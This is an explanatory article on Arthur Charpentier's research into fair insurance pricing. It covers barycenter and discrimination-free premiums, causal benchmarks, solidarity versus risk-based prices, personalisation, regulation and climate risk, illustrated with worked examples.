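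The drawback of parity is that two people who both cost €250 can pay different premiums. In group A, €250 is a high premium, at the 75 per cent rank, and it rises to €350. In group B, it is a low premium, at the 12.5 per cent rank, and it falls to €175. The person in A then pays twice as much as the person in B, although they differ only in their group.

In this example, multiplying all of A's premiums by 1.4 and B's by 0.7 would give the same result, because the two distributions have the same shape. With real data the shapes differ. Charpentier and colleagues used 12,437 French motor policies, on which 8.94 per cent of men and 8.20 per cent of women had a claim in the year. Simple scaling would lower men's predictions by 3 per cent and raise women's by about 6 per cent. Under the barycenter method, women also pay more despite having fewer claims, and the size of the increase depends heavily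 on the prediction model. A woman with a predicted probability of 10 per cent moves to 10.38 per cent with a GLM and 12.80 per cent with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. These figures need some caution, because the paper's table uses scaling factors that disagree with its text.

Insurers may have to consider gender and age together. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, correct for one attribute, then apply the same operation to the result for the next. They show that the order of the attributes does not affect the final price, because for distributions of a single number, such as a premium, a barycenter of barycenters is the overall barycenter. The sequence also allows partial corrections. For example, an insurer could remove all of the gender gap but only half of the age gap, which would be difficult after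 merging the two attributes into one variable.

Hu and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the gaps for each attribute separately, which can miss differences between combinations of attributes. If young men and older women pay €300 while young women and older men pay €100, there is no gap by gender or by age. Their global formula would detect the €200 difference because it treats every combination as its own group.

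### The SCOR-UQAM project

Much of this research was part of a project that Charpentier led from 2023 to 2026, funded by the foundation of the reinsurer SCOR. The project aimed to reduce biases in pricing algorithms that could disadvantage people because of gender, race, religion or origin. The SCOR Foundation also mentions the reputational problems that insurers face, so the funder has a commercial interest in the subject. According to the final report, the project involved six doctoral students (including Fernandes Machado), five postdoctoral fellows and twelve interns. Its outputs include EquiPy, a Python package for the sequential method.

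Charpentier also supervises the doctoral student Olivier Côté, with Marie-Pier Côté of Université Laval in Québec. The three sent joint comments to Ontario's insurance regulator (Charpentier, Côté and Côté, 2024).

### Causal graphs and five kinds of premium

*A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to examine why a variable predicts claims. It defines direct and indirect discrimination with these graphs and sorts fair premiums into five families. In the example of the 200 drivers, one arrow might run from gender to the choice of car, another from the car to claims, and a third from gender directly to claims. Comparing claims for powerful and small cars would then mix the effect of the car with the effect of the driver's gender.

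Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, turned the families into five benchmarks that an actuary can compute:

- The best-estimate premium, m(x, s), uses everything, including the sensitive attribute.
- The unaware premium leaves the attribute out and is therefore open to proxy discrimination.
- The aware premium controls for the attribute, so that permitted variables cannot stand in for it.
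- The corrective premium has a similar distribution in every group, as the barycenter premium does.
- The hyperaware premium comes as close as possible to the corrective one without giving two people with the same permitted characteristics different prices.

The aware premium corresponds to the "discrimination-free" price that Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich proposed in 2022:

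Σ P(s) m(x, s).

It differs from the unaware premium in one symbol. The weights are the shares of men and women in the whole portfolio, P(s), instead of their shares among people with characteristics x. Knowing the car no longer helps the insurer to guess the driver's gender. For the 200 drivers, the premiums in euros are:

| Driver | Best estimate | Unaware | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
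| Man, powerful car | 400 | 360 | 300 |
| Woman, powerful car | 200 | 360 | 300 |
| Man, small car | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Woman, small car | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Average man | 360 | 312 | 270 |
| Average woman | 120 | 168 | 180 |

Côté and colleagues define proxy vulnerability as the unaware premium minus the aware one. In this example, it is +€60 for powerful cars and −€30 for small ones. They also computed it for about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with credit score as the sensitive attribute. If the insurer simply left out the score, most policyholders might get a modest rebate, but a minority could pay 15 to 30 per cent too much. The main use of the toolbox is to find such a minority, which averages would hide.

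The calculation assumes that the insurer knows everyone's sensitive attribute, which many insurers do not record, and that no unobserved factor distorts the comparison. The authors altered the partner insurer's prices to protect confidentiality, so the study cannot show whether that company's prices were fair.

A related question is what a woman's premium would have been had she been a man. Changing only her recorded gender is too crude, because she might also have had a different car. Work led by Fernandes Machado uses sequential transport to construct this comparison, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) places the approach among the methods for assessing counterfactual fairness.

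### One portfolio or the whole market

The toolbox also assumes that the insurer's customers are a representative sample, which they rarely are because people choose their insurer partly by price, as the simulated customers did in the pricing games. The Côtés and Charpentier described the consequences in a 2024 preprint on selection bias. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, they argue that a portfolio contains the wrong mix of people and that those within each segment are also a selected group.

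Premiums that are fair within each insurer may not be fair across the market. Suppose one insurer charges everyone €200 and another charges everyone €300. Both satisfy demographic parity, but if 80 per cent of men are with the cheaper insurer and 80 per cent of women are with the more expensive one, men pay €220 on average and women pay €280.

The discrimination-free price has a similar weakness, because it depends on the insurer's mix of men and women. With equal numbers of each, the price for a powerful car was €300. An insurer with 70 per cent men would calculate 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 200 = €340 from the same risk estimates. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, writes the weights as a separate probability, so the market's shares of men and women can replace the insurer's. But an insurer may not know those shares, and using them does not correct for customers who differ from the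 market in unobserved ways. A paper by the Côtés and Charpentier, which the SCOR Foundation lists for July 2026, examines when market-wide fair premiums can be recovered from data on such customers.

### Equal premiums or no proxies

Groups can still pay different average premiums under the discrimination-free price. In the table, men pay €270 on average and women €180, because more men drive powerful cars. Defenders of this price consider the difference fair because the men are paying for their cars. Demographic parity would bring both averages to €240.

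The case for parity is strongest when the data reflect past discrimination. In the United States, lenders and insurers avoided "redlined" districts, many of whose residents were Black, and the poor condition of houses there then became a seemingly legitimate reason for high premiums. Even if insurers no longer infer race from address, the condition of the houses still raises premiums.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) objects that parity ignores differences in risk and makes some groups subsidise others. Women in the example would pay twice what they cost, and an insurer not bound by the rule could lure them away. Parity therefore works best when it applies to the whole market. Private health insurers in Ireland charge uniform premiums within each plan, but this depends on a scheme that compensates insurers for unequal risks.

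The barycenter premium also raises a legal problem because it uses a person's group to set the price, which is direct discrimination under the European rule that a man and a woman with the same characteristics must pay the same. The hyperaware premium avoids this but does not achieve exact parity. The discrimination-free price also complies, but in the example it averages €225 against claims of €240, so the insurer must raise it by about 7 per cent to break even.

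Regulators have mostly worried about proxies for protected attributes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) interprets New York's rules as addressing this concern and describes a test, associated with Colorado's rules, that puts the protected attribute back into the regression and checks whether the weight on a variable such as a credit score changes. If it does, the score was acting as a proxy. European guidelines are more lenient and allow true risk factors that correlate with gender.

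Recent theory treats accuracy and non-discrimination as separate aims and measures the trade-off between them. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) proved that the mix of groups can be made similar across price classes only up to a limit if everyone is still to pay the price of their own risk. Past that limit, making the mix more similar makes premiums less accurate. Wüthrich helped to devise the discrimination-free price, but he and his co-authors do not favour either aim in this paper.

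The terminology is still unsettled. In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose a scale from actuarial fairness to solidarity, and an insurer or regulator can choose any point between the two. Their solidarity premium is E[Y | X], which Lindholm and his co-authors regard as indirectly discriminatory. The woman with the powerful car would pay €360 under it.

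## Public views on discrimination, personalised prices and AI

Calculating the premiums in the previous section does not settle which of them people ought to pay. Charpentier has addressed that question in interviews, newspaper articles and two books. The clearest short statement of his position is *Actuarial ethics and the future of the profession* (2024), an interview with Jennifer Baker in the magazine *The European Actuary*.

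### Accuracy and ethics

Charpentier starts from the premise that insurers must distinguish between customers. "Actuaries are paid to discriminate", he told Baker, though only with respect to risk. The idea that people who take more risks should pay more is usually called actuarial fairness, a name Charpentier considers misleading. Economists introduced the term, he said, and "it's about efficiency and accuracy, not ethics". Even if an insurer is right that one person will cost more than another, it doesn't follow that the first person should pay the difference.

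Charpentier thinks that whether insurers should charge someone more depends partly on choice. He considers a higher premium legitimate for someone who takes up an extreme sport, but much harder to defend for someone with a hearing disability, which nobody wants. He concedes that the line between the two is difficult to draw. A nurse who drives home at 3 a.m., for example, chose the job but probably not the shift. Nobody chooses their age either, yet insurers almost everywhere charge young drivers more and few people object, perhaps because all older people were once young.

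Choice alone therefore can't determine which differences an insurer may price, and the law also sets limits. Charpentier said that if the law forbids prices that depend on gender, actuaries have to respect it even when their data show a real difference. He gave the example of pensions, where women's longer lives affect the cost.

In 1909 Kansas required insurance prices to be "not unfairly discriminatory". The rule allowed insurers to discriminate but did not define what would make discrimination unfair. *Machine Learning, Fairness and Insurance* (Charpentier and Barry, 2022) discusses the rule in its history of the subject. Laurence Barry, an independent actuary and researcher at the PARI research chair in Paris, has been Charpentier's main co-author on these questions.

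Even someone who accepts all of this may ask why a private insurer should compensate people for bad luck in life. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes chance solidarity from risk solidarity. In chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of whichever accidents occur. Every insurance contract involves this, and it needs no moral motive, because each member gains from it. In risk solidarity, low-risk people subsidise high-risk people. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) classes car insurance and most other kinds as chance solidarity, and points out that demographic parity requires risk solidarity whenever two groups differ in average risk. On this view, a government that wants to help people with disabilities should use taxes and benefits rather than insurance premiums.

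Barry and Charpentier (2023) argue in *Melting contestation* that the basic promise of insurance is to protect the most vulnerable, and that keeping this promise sometimes means accepting subsidies between groups. Their case is strongest for cover that people cannot do without, such as compulsory car insurance or the home insurance that a mortgage lender demands, because the opposing argument from mutual advantage assumes that people are free to refuse insurance.

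### Who gets to object

*Melting contestation* sorts past disputes over insurance prices into three kinds. In some, critics accused actuaries of building their own prejudices about respectable behaviour into supposedly objective models. In others, critics accepted that a variable predicted claims but denied that it caused them, as with credit scores. The third kind concerns variables that do cause claims. A gene may shorten a person's life, but most countries ban the use of genetic data in health insurance because they have decided that everyone should share that risk.

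Only the first two complaints are about errors. Better data might remove a prejudice or expose a false cause, but a more accurate model of genetic risk would make the third problem worse. This contrast makes Charpentier's distinction between accuracy and ethics more concrete than it is in the interview.

Machine learning affects all three. Barry and Charpentier note that social prejudices persist in the data, even though automation was supposed to remove the actuary's prejudices. Algorithms also rely on correlations without making them explicit, and proxies can undo a ban on using a variable. An earlier paper, *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022), described some algorithmic biases as renewed versions of those in earlier debates.

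Their more original claim is that complex models can make it harder for people to protest against how they are grouped. Groups such as women or people with a genetic disease have legal protection because somebody argued for it, in public or in court. Mathematical measures of fairness take the list of protected groups as given. But people can only object to a distinction they can see. In a traditional price table, everyone in a district can see that their postcode multiplies the premium by 1.4 and complain together. With a complex model, each customer may receive a separate explanation, for example that the age of the car added €38 and the address €21. Each explanation can be correct while nobody learns that the whole district pays more. Barry and Charpentier therefore ask whether insurers should keep the old tables, whose parameters are explicit and open to challenge.

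That would mean giving up some accuracy, and another remedy might sacrifice less. A regulator could require insurers to publish average effects by district or occupation, whatever model they use. The toolbox that Charpentier developed with Olivier and Marie-Pier Côté already helps users look for overcharged minorities. But users must first name the sensitive attribute, so they cannot use it to discover a group that nobody has thought to protect. The objection in *Melting contestation* applies to much of Charpentier's own technical work.

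### The case against ever finer prices

Insurers often present personalised prices as good for the customer, but Charpentier replied to Baker that "usually if it's good for you, it will be bad for someone else". He described insurance as a sort of zero-sum game, because insurance companies don't create money but collect premiums and pay them out to people with losses.

Suppose 1,000 drivers each pay €200, which exactly covers claims of €200,000. The insurer installs monitoring devices and advertises a €50 discount for the 600 most careful drivers. The discount reduces revenue by €30,000, so the other 400 must each pay €75 more to cover the claims. Charpentier wrote about personalised premiums in *The Conversation* in August 2025. The article's French title, as given in the SCOR Foundation's list of his publications, describes cheaper prices through AI as a slippery slope.

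Charpentier also doubts the data insurers use. Insurers once relied on what customers and claims handlers told them, but now they buy satellite images, flood records and credit scores, often without knowing how or why they were collected. He has worked with satellite pictures of houses and found that the colour of a roof can make it hard to tell the building from its shadow. He imagined an insurer raising a customer's premium because of a swimming pool that doesn't exist. Customers usually have no way to correct such errors, he said.

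Even correct data may not stay useful. Charpentier cited Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, then it's no longer a measure". People who know that something affects their premium will act on it, as drivers do when they leave small dents unreported to keep a *bonus-malus* discount. Software may soon make such behaviour much easier. The September/October 2026 issue of *Actuarial Review*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, carries an article by Samiksha Padiyar on AI agents that help consumers compare offers, optimise quotes and challenge claims decisions. An agent that can request hundreds of quotes could find out which answers lower the price, but it might also help the customer without a pool correct the record.

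### The economists' reply

One of economists' two main arguments for prices that follow risk is adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk customers to leave when everyone pays the same. For example, an insurer might cover three equally large groups with expected claims of €100, €200 and €300, whose members will pay up to 40 per cent more than their expected claims. At a uniform price of €200, the first group leaves because its members will pay at most €140. The remaining customers cost €250 on average, so the price rises to €250. The middle group then pays €50 more than it would under risk-based prices, and the lowest-risk group has no insurance.

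*Better Together?* (2021), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that equal prices can drive people out and raise costs for everyone who stays, including those least able to tolerate an increase. But it also finds that equal prices can last under some conditions, most easily when the two groups' risks are fairly close and the high-risk group is much larger. The small low-risk group then has a reason to stay, because a large pool needs a smaller safety margin per person.

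Adverse selection is also weaker in practice than in the simplest models. Drivers cannot legally go without liability cover, so they can switch insurers but not leave the market. Researchers have found the reverse of adverse selection in some markets, where cautious people buy the most insurance and have the fewest accidents.

The other argument is prevention, which directly challenges the zero-sum claim. In the example of the 1,000 drivers, total claims stayed at €200,000. If the discount makes people drive better and claims fall by 10 per cent, the other 400 drivers pay only €25 more instead of €75. If claims fall by 15 per cent, they pay nothing extra. Charpentier's description of insurance as a zero-sum game therefore holds except to the extent that prices prevent accidents. The size of that effect for different risks is an empirical question, which he did not address in the interview.

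Goodhart's law complicates the economists' case as well. A discount for keeping to the speed limit encourages people to drive more slowly, as intended, but a discount for rarely braking sharply may make some people hesitate to brake when they should. Finer measurement helps prevention only when it measures a cause of accidents that the driver controls.

Charpentier accepts much of the economists' argument. He accepts higher prices for risks that people choose, because prices can influence those choices. In his work with the Côtés on governance, discussed below, he also acknowledges that solidarity can make markets less efficient. But he rejects the inference that an efficient price is a just one. Charging more for a hearing disability, for example, creates no useful incentive, because the person cannot improve their hearing in response.

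### Why personalised insurance has spread slowly

People have predicted for more than a decade that big data would give everyone an individual price. Barry and Charpentier examined these predictions in *Personalization as a Promise* (2020), mainly through car insurance. Insurers had always grouped people into classes and treated the members of each class as identical, but devices in cars now record how each person drives. Barry and Charpentier concluded that research using such data had not yet moved from classes to individuals.

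The randomness of accidents helps to explain this. Suppose drivers' true claim rates average 7 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, which is a large difference in risk. Under the usual Poisson model for counts, luck contributes a variance of 0.07 and real differences contribute 0.035², or about 0.0012. An insurer that knew every driver's rate exactly could therefore explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in one year's claims. It could still use the rates to attract lower-risk drivers, but each individual price would be very hard to check against actual claims.

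*Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance* (Charpentier and Xavier Vamparys, 2025), first published in French in 2023, identifies eight obstacles to personalising insurance. Some insurers hold entrenched beliefs, many have little interest in new models, and large ones change slowly. Customers are reluctant to use connected devices. Collecting and using data poses problems, as does explaining the resulting prices, and there are ethical or social objections. The remaining obstacle is the collective nature of insurance.

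Their subtitle asks whether personalisation has failed or is merely late, and the list supports both answers. Inertia and lack of interest can disappear within a few years if one competitor profits from the new methods, and better tools may make prices easier to explain. But the collective nature of insurance will not go away, because people buy insurance to exchange an uncertain loss for a share of everybody's losses.

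More recent evidence fits the part about inertia. Actuarial Post's *The moment of AI truth for property & casualty insurance* reports that in a 2026 survey of property and casualty insurers by the consultancy Capgemini, 60 per cent were still exploring AI or testing prototypes, and 42 per cent tracked no measure of its results. The survey covers AI in general, including claims handling, so it provides little evidence about prices. It suggests that slow adoption is not limited to personalised insurance, which slightly favours the "late" answer.

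### From the model to the society around it

*Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness* (2024) is a textbook for students and practitioners with a basic knowledge of probability. It has four parts, on predictive models, data, fairness and mitigation, in that order, according to the contents listed by the French bookseller Lavoisier. The part on fairness has separate chapters for groups and for individuals. The last part is organised by when the actuary intervenes: before fitting the model, by changing the data; during fitting, as in adversarial learning; or afterwards, as in the barycenter method. The book's underlying thesis is that discrimination is a technical problem as well as a legal one, so actuaries need to know which kind of fairness they are trying to achieve.

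In August 2026, Charpentier put the draft of *Risk-Priced Society* and a French version, *La société au prix du risque*, into open review, which lets readers comment before the book is final. The subtitle, *Insurance, Algorithms, and Climate in the Age of Prediction*, adds climate to the earlier book's concerns, and the title shifts the emphasis from the fairness of a pricing model to a society that puts a price on risk. Over the same period, Charpentier's articles shifted similarly, focusing increasingly on who should share risks with whom.

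### AI, data and regulation

Charpentier told Baker that actuaries need to understand black-box models before they use them. His example was California, where many insurers withdrew because of wildfires. He said one problem behind those withdrawals was that most software for forecasting such risks is opaque. If the insurer and the homeowner cannot see why a house has a bad score, they cannot tell whether clearing the brush around it would help.

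He also said that existing AI regulation was "not well suited for insurance", but did not name the gaps. The EU's AI Act, which became law that year, may be an example. It classes AI systems that price life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not those that price car or home insurance, where much of the research on proxy discrimination has been done.

Charpentier compared two European data projects with conflicting aims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal information, while the proposed Financial Data Access regulation (FIDA) would let banks, insurers and third parties share customers' data. He wondered how privacy could survive that. He still preferred Europe to North America, where companies can buy a lot of information from data brokers and customers have no right to make an insurer forget. Someone who recovered from cancer years ago may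 find that the record still counts against them. In February 2026, he and David Schraub extended the subject to criminal records in a paper on the right to be forgotten and inclusive insurance.

Charpentier said that European regulation was going in a good direction, but also that insurance needs very good regulation and that he did not really see it in Europe. These remarks are compatible if he meant that Europe protects privacy well but has not dealt with the way one customer's gain becomes another's loss. Claudio Senatore Reso, vice chair of the European actuarial association's working group on data and AI, also wants changes, and called for updated actuarial standards in an interview with Baker (2026), *Addressing AI risk in the industry*.

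Charpentier has presented his views to regulators and practitioners. He spoke at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024 on how to avoid pitfalls in measuring discrimination. He also helps organise the *Workshop on Fairness and Discrimination in Insurance* at Université Laval, which brings together researchers, regulators, actuaries and lawyers. Its 2024 edition drew more than 120 participants. In June 2026 the British magazine *The Actuary* published his article "The price of proof", on insurance policies for an AI-enabled world. A 2025 preprint with Suzie Grondin and Philipp Ratz, listed on Freakonometrics, is about a different problem for regulators, algorithms that learn to collude on prices without human intervention.

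### Adequacy, solidarity and causal legitimacy

In September 2026 Charpentier published a paper on what he calls the trilemma of fair insurance pricing. The three aims in its title are actuarial adequacy, solidarity and causal legitimacy. Marie-Pier Côté's publication list at Université Laval names her and Olivier Côté as co-authors. The three researchers had proposed a very similar scheme in a working paper the year before, which Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025) summarises. Each aim has a drawback. Prices that follow risk can deepen social inequality, solidarity can make the market less efficient, and causal reasoning depends on assumptions that may be impossible to verify.

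The 200 drivers from the previous section show how the aims conflict. Let the best-estimate premium stand for adequacy and a uniform premium for solidarity. For causal legitimacy, take the discrimination-free premium, raised by about 7 per cent to break even. The premiums in euros are:

| Driver | Adequacy | Solidarity | Causal legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, powerful car | 400 | 240 | 320 |
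| Woman, powerful car | 200 | 240 | 320 |
| Man, small car | 200 | 240 | 160 |
| Woman, small car | 100 | 240 | 160 |

All three columns bring in the same total. The woman with the powerful car pays least under adequacy and most under causal legitimacy, while the man with the same car would prefer solidarity. The causal column also assumes that the €160 difference between the two cars is due to the cars themselves. If reckless people tend to choose powerful cars, part of that difference is due to recklessness, and an insurer could not tell how much from data on gender, cars and claims alone.

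The scale from Zhang and colleagues limits subsidies and guarantees that the insurer stays solvent, but it does not address the third aim. Two premiums with the same subsidy can differ in whether the reasons behind them are legitimate. The scale does, however, give a decision-maker a number to set. Charpentier and the Côtés recommend balancing the three principles, which makes the trade-offs explicit, but somebody must still decide how much each principle should count.

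### Solidarity in a changing climate

Climate risk is a difficult case for all of these ideas because it varies greatly by location and some people are less able to move than others. Charpentier told Baker that insurers know almost exactly which areas are likely to flood and do not want to sell cover there. He compared this "bluelining" with redlining in the United States, because the people left uninsured may again be poor communities and minorities.

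According to IRMa Grenoble, a French institute for the study of major hazards, more frequent claims and finer models had made premiums in British flood zones unaffordable for the most vulnerable households by 2013. A reinsurance pool called Flood Re began in 2016, with prices that depend on a household's resources instead of its flood risk. France has had a broader form of solidarity since 1982 through its CatNat scheme, which adds the same percentage to every home insurance premium, whatever the local danger. Actuaries have begun to discuss pools for other risks. *Unfair by design* (2026), a paper from the IFoA, the British actuarial institute, considers a "Motor Re" for car insurance.

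Charpentier's sympathies are clearly with solidarity. He and Barry argued in the title of a May 2026 opinion article that data and AI will not replace solidarity in the face of climate risks. He has also worked on using taxes to pay for disasters, with regions taking part in a common pool.

Economists object that cheap insurance hides danger. The EDHEC Climate Institute describes premiums as signals of risk and warns that, if they are too low, capital will go to the wrong places. A family that pays the same on a flood plain as on a hill has less reason to choose the hill. Charpentier shares the worry about where people build, but he wants actuaries to act earlier, by lobbying against building houses in risky areas or at least warning of the danger. He also wants them to contribute to the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Solidarity and prevention can be combined. Flood Re, for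 instance, does not cover homes built since 2009, so it protects people who already live in a flood zone without making new houses there cheaper to insure.

The signal is also less precise than the objection implies, or than Charpentier suggested in 2024. His August 2026 paper on urban flooding concerns models that disagree because of equifinality, where different models can fit the same observations equally well. A premium then depends partly on which model the insurer happened to choose, as with his three models of the 2003 heat wave. If a family's street is safe in one model and dangerous in another, the insurer's choice could raise the premium far more than any decision the family makes.
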